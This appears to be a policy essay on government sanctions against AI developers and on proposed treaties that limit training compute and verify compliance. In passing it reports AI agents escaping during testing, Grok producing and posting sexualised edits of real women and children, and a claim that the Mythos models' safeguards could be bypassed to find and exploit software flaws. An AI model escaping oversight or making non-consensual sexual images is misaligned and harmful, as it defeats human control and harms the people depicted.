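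On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone under these rules, so the penalties remained a threat.

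The companies have some reason to doubt that fines will follow. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* says experts doubt the Act covers these accidents, although a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. US tariff threats over European digital rules could also make the Commission more cautious.

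Earlier European enforcement gives mixed evidence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that social media companies took the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, more seriously once the Commission began investigating them, although none paid a fine in the first year. By contrast, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that Google changed its search results in September 2026, less than two months after it was fined under the Digital Markets Act. Complying could not undo the fine, so Google was probably trying to avoid further penalties.

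Campaigners want the Commission to carry out its threats over AI early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". According to a second open letter, summarised by Uuk, regulators rely on developers' own statements for the most demanding duties. Fining companies for missing documents would not solve this, because a developer could file everything on time and still test its models badly.

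### Grok and the undressed photographs

xAI gave way much faster in January 2026. Around the New Year, users of X were asking its Grok chatbot to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

| Date | Government action | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 January | The British regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation, and ministers raised the possibility of a ban | Limited image generation on X to paying users |
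| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12–14 January | Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes |
| 23 January–1 February | Malaysia and then Indonesia restored access | Promised further safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation of X | |

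Indonesia carried out its threat of a sanction on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Britain threatened sanctions but imposed none, although Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block the service.

xAI's first change came before any country had blocked Grok, so it was a response to unimposed sanctions and public anger. It was also weak. Paying users could still make the images, and others could use the separate Grok app. The more substantial change followed the two blocks by only a few days, but the British and Californian investigations began in the same period. The blocks may have convinced xAI that larger countries would act too, or it may have feared Ofcom more than the loss of users in Southeast Asia.

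The demand that xAI prevent Grok from undressing people in images was unusually easy to meet, which helps explain the quick response. Complying did not require xAI to delay its next model or give up training data. Malaysia lifted its block within two weeks, which also showed companies targeted by other governments that a concession could lead a government to ease restrictions.

xAI had changed its product, but users could still get much of what governments had objected to. In February Reuters reporters found that Grok would produce sexualised images of people even after being told that the people shown had not consented. In October Biometric Update listed X and xAI as the companies that the ICO would investigate, while ten others had offered improvements.

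European lawmakers also wrote a more specific rule. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Any further changes to Grok in Europe will be harder to interpret, because xAI now has a legal duty to make them as well as a reason to avoid bad publicity.

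### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic faced a clearer threat from the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the evening of 27 February to meet the Pentagon's demands. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label usually meant for businesses tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to provide what the military wanted. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

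The threat became a sanction the next day, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth formally made the designation on 5 March. *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) warned that the designation could force partners such as Nvidia to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which would do far more damage than losing a military contract.

The threats failed even though they came with a specific demand and a short deadline from a government willing to act. Anthropic had built its reputation partly on caution, so giving in could have damaged the trust of its employees and customers. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company whose sales were growing quickly. Amodei also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that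 it was essential to it.

Anthropic may also have doubted that the wider sanction would survive in court. It sued on 9 March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its views. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law. A company can lose customers while it waits for a decision, even if it eventually wins.

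The Pentagon had an alternative supplier, which made the threat easier to carry out. After Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified military networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar and even stricter limits on surveillance and autonomous force. If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Other companies might conclude that their relations with the administration matter more than the terms they offer, which would make them less likely to believe that complying will protect them.

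Four senior senators from both parties urged the two sides to settle and warned that a designation "without credible evidence" could benefit China. As in the disputes over China's trade status, the target could see that the sender's own politicians were divided.

### An export restriction without a warning

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before making its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person, including employees in the United States. The letter took effect at once, so Anthropic had no comparable chance to comply first. According to an analysis carried by Mondaq, a US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

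Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreign users at such short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone, including American customers whom the government had not meant to cut off. With a few days' warning, Anthropic might have been able to block only foreign users or fix the weakness. Officials may have thought any delay would give attackers time to exploit the weakness.

Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. The exemptions show that officials were willing to negotiate, but the first letter was an actual restriction on access rather than a threat that failed.

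The letter may have worked as a threat to other developers. On the day of the second letter, another American company said it had shown its new models to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of approved partners. A presidential order of 2 June had already encouraged such voluntary cooperation, so the company might have done the same without Anthropic's example, but that recent example had shown how abruptly the government could restrict a model.

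An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology in itself, and the letter contradicted its earlier advice on remote access.

### How companies differ from states

A company can often comply in one market and continue as before in another. X said in January that it would block Grok from making certain images in countries where they were illegal. Limiting changes to one market makes it easier for a company to comply, but a threat from one country may then change nothing elsewhere. However, Anthropic could not separate its users quickly enough in June, so one government's order affected its customers everywhere.

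Developers also depend more heavily on their home government than most states depend on any one foreign power. An American company can withdraw a model from Europe and keep its other customers, but it cannot easily move its staff, data centres and contracts out of the United States. This should make threats from Washington more powerful, but the Pentagon dispute shows that a company may still resist if it thinks giving in would damage its business more than resisting would.

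Courts make a sanction less likely to survive when the government's legal case is weak, which encourages a company to refuse its demands. They can also protect a company that has complied from further punishment. Judicial review may therefore make a regulator's threats less frightening and its promises of relief more believable. A state that faces American export controls, by contrast, usually has no court that can order the US government to lift them.

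Employees and customers can make it harder for a company to comply with a threat or to resist it. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But government contractors had reason to stop using Claude, because they had their own contracts to protect. xAI had less public support to gain by defending what Grok was doing, and its users were among the people whose photographs others had altered.

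A company under pressure from abroad can ask its own government to retaliate. Bloomberg notes that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington, so the European Commission must consider how the United States might respond, even though the AI Act regulates companies.

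## What a certification system for AI rules would need

The US government and the European Commission each decide for themselves whether an AI company has broken their rules and what the penalty should be. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would give part of this work to a separate body. None of these agreements is in force, so the proposals can show how governments might design a threat of sanctions, but not whether it would work.

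### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to put the agreed standards into law and show that it could enforce them. In one version of the plan, the country's regulators would license the largest AI models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed AI firms and report large training runs.

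The organisation would leave penalties to its members, which would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. The design comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies audit governments and individual states act on the results. The US aviation regulator, for example, can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards.

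Members could also make enforcement a condition of their own certificates, so that a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour might lose its certificate too. Governments usually have to act together to punish a breach, and each would rather leave that to the others. This rule would make punishment the default unless they agreed to withhold it, which should raise *p*, the target's estimate of the chance that a sanction follows refusal. But if one large market left the system, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement might not survive.

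The plan would require members to write the trade restrictions into law "after some lead time", but doesn't specify how long. A country could regain its trade by obtaining a certificate. It would need one to receive chips, but a country that reformed its regulator and obtained a certificate could still be refused them, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. This keeps *q*, the risk of a sanction despite compliance, high. Relief was more certain under the Montreal Protocol, because non-members could escape its trade ban by keeping to its limits.

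Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major states could start the system and use the loss of trade to draw in others. Their proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need separate rules. This exclusion makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into a military programme.

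### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much stricter plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. They think such a system could plausibly cause human extinction.

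The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

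An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would oversee the treaty. A government that suspected another of cheating would notify the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try other measures, such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

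The draft treaty has explicit threats and very short deadlines for answering a complaint, but no deadline for the council's decision and no period in which a country could put things right before sanctions began. A government that used force would have to publish its conditions for stopping, and would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous activity had ended. The draft has no such terms for lifting economic sanctions, although governments are supposed to try sanctions before force.

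### A rule that inspectors can check

Both plans rely on the amount of computing because nobody can reliably certify that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier treaty proposals and found that most set a limit on training compute. The limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Tests of what a model can do are a weaker basis for a finding, because small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be no help to an amateur who wants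 to build a weapon. A certifier could therefore confirm that a country enforces its licensing rules, but not that its models are harmless.

A limit on computing also becomes less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only about 10²² after a little over four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could do that in about a week. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. That ban would be much harder to police, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

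### What inspectors could see

Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly authorities could find clusters (groups of connected chips) and how soon each cluster could exceed the upper limit. They measure each cluster's size by the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities would have registered all clusters of this size |
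|---|---:|---|
| 100,000 H100s | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

These are the proposers' own estimates, and they assume governments have already started looking before the treaty takes effect. The largest sites are hard to hide because satellites can detect their buildings, waste heat and power lines. Intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips as well. The proposers are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 might be quite difficult to find. For these, inspectors would depend more on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

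The draft gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but its proposers expect the smallest ones to take up to two years, so a government could miss the deadline in good faith. Smuggled chips make the task harder. The proposers think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would be enough for 100 clusters of 1,000.

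Inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as where they are, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one. Training currently needs faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training. They could also measure power use and rerun part of the declared work. Secure devices on the chips might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think the devices need another two to five years of development. A building's power use can mislead, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use about as much electricity as a large data centre.

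Even a certifier with good evidence may be unable to show it, because governments that learn of a secret site from a spy or an intercepted message will want to protect the source. Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accepts such intelligence in confidence but can check it independently. They concede that a recommendation without its technical reasons would be less persuasive. A state facing a trade ban would have good grounds to call the evidence political, as China did when the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026.

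Some governments would also need help collecting evidence in their own countries. The certification plan would let them ask the international body to monitor their AI companies. This could have helped Malaysia, whose trade minister did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. The option would also make a government's motives easier to judge, since one that refused affordable inspectors could no longer blame a lack of staff.

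### A breach on the calendar

Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and a company secretly breaks the rule using 1,000 H100s. The company releases a major model every six months, as Moonshot did between July 2025 and July 2026. After a violation is found, the host state's trading partners have 60 days to decide on a sanction, the same time the Pelly Amendment gives the president to report to Congress. The host state then has 150 days to correct the violation, the same period the MATCH Act would give America's allies.

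| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The company starts the unreported training run |
| 12 January | The run passes the legal limit and ends |
| 1 February | The company releases the model |
| 1 March | A whistleblower reports the run |
| 1 April | The certifier finds a violation |
| 31 May | The trading partners decide to stop chip exports unless the state complies |
| 1 August | The company releases its next model |
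| 28 October | The cure period ends and the sanction can begin |

The company completes the violation 79 days before the finding and 289 days before the sanction. Faster detection would not solve the problem, because even if the certifier had made its finding on the day training began, the 210 days between finding and sanction would still have run until 30 July, two days before the next release.

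The threat could still affect later conduct. The host state might close the cluster in April to keep its chip supply, and a company that expected this might not start the run. But if the state can avoid the sanction by having the model withdrawn in October, the company keeps nearly nine months of sales revenue. Governments can exploit slow litigation at the World Trade Organization in the same way. Withdrawal achieves even less if the company has published the model's weights.

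The superintelligence treaty's procedure could be fast enough in some cases. If a whistleblower reported the run on 2 January and another government complained that day, the accused government's explanation would be due by 7 January. Inspectors could enter on 8 January, four days before the run ended. However, this timeline requires an almost immediate tip and immediate agreement between the United States and China. On 10,000 chips, the same run would take 29 hours and end before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint.

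A 150-day cure period makes more sense for a weak regulator than for a secret training run. Governments need months to pass laws and train inspectors, and Thailand took almost four years to reform its fisheries. A certification system could give a government time to repair its regulator but stop chip deliveries to a suspect data centre at once.

### Rivals as judges

The countries that control AI chips also compete to build the best models. A finding by the United States against China, or the reverse, could delay a rival's next model, so the accused state would suspect a commercial motive. Trager and colleagues recognise this difficulty. The IAEA is helped by the established nuclear powers' common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, but the largest powers have less in common on AI.

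The proposal would give both leading and less advanced AI states seats on the organisation's board, together with technical experts and civil society groups. National regulators would inspect their own companies, which would give foreign officials less chance to learn trade secrets. But American officials would then judge American companies and Chinese officials Chinese ones, while the certifier mainly checked whether each regulator was doing its job. A government that wanted its developers to beat foreign rivals could appear to comply without enforcing the rules.

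Scher and colleagues rely instead on mutual suspicion. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both countries. This would make it harder for either country to hide a violation, but it would also expose more secrets to a rival.

Because the council acts by consensus, either country could also block an inspection of its own data centres and so protect itself from a formal finding. To get around this, the proposal would let any member impose sanctions or use force on credible evidence without waiting for the council. Members would promise not to retaliate against justified action. But a government that had just lost a data centre to an air strike would be unlikely to keep that promise, and China has already shown that it can retaliate against much milder measures by restricting rare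 earths. The treaty would therefore provide better evidence against the two largest powers but little new leverage over them. Smaller countries have no veto and would face both powers at once, so they should find the threat much more believable.

The treaty would also require large sacrifices from the leading AI states. Its proponents acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful technology, hurting industry and ending America's lead. In mid-2025, they thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, the two powers would comply mainly out of fear of the technology, and sanctions would matter chiefly for other countries.

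### False alarms

A certifier that looks for rare violations will often accuse the innocent. Suppose it screens 1,000 buildings that use a lot of power, and 10 of them hide illegal training. If its methods flag 90% of the guilty buildings and 2% of the innocent ones, it will flag 9 guilty and about 20 innocent buildings. Sanctions based on this screening alone would mostly hit countries that had complied, and would also raise *q* for everyone else.

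The superintelligence treaty has some safeguards against this. The accused state can explain itself, inspectors can visit before the council acts, and each side must approve the members of the inspection team. The council would also review any use of force afterwards and could punish a government for misusing it, but this would not undo the destruction of a data centre. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a mistake in counting operations could become an emergency.

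Trade restrictions are easier to reverse than air strikes. A temporary halt to new deliveries, with a fixed date for an inspection, would do even less damage if the accusation proved false.

### When one breach is too many

Most of the older threats concerned harm that built up over time. If Japan took too many whales in one season, the United States could still press it to take fewer in the next. But a sufficiently dangerous AI model might do irreparable harm before anyone could impose a sanction.

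Scher and colleagues reply that governments should therefore act before training starts. Developers would have to submit their code, data and expected computing use in advance. Inspectors would monitor the permitted runs, and the technical body could pause any that showed worrying abilities. The runs would also show early on if smaller models were becoming more capable, so that the technical body could lower the limits. Under the certification plan, companies would give regulators details of a model before building it, which is a milder form of early warning.

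Advance reports don't cover undeclared training runs, so the treaty's main protection against them is its limit on chips. No one could keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site, and 16 H100s would need two years to reach the upper training limit. Both limits are low because nobody knows how much computing would be dangerous. Low limits give more time to react, but they also ban many harmless projects and make governments less willing to join.

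The limit on chips is a form of denial, but threats would still help get governments to accept it. Unlike a training run, an undeclared cluster remains a violation for as long as it exists, and a government can correct it by declaring the chips and admitting inspectors. A finding of violation, a deadline for correcting it and a promise of relief could therefore work against a state that refused to register its chips, even if they came too late to stop it from training a model.
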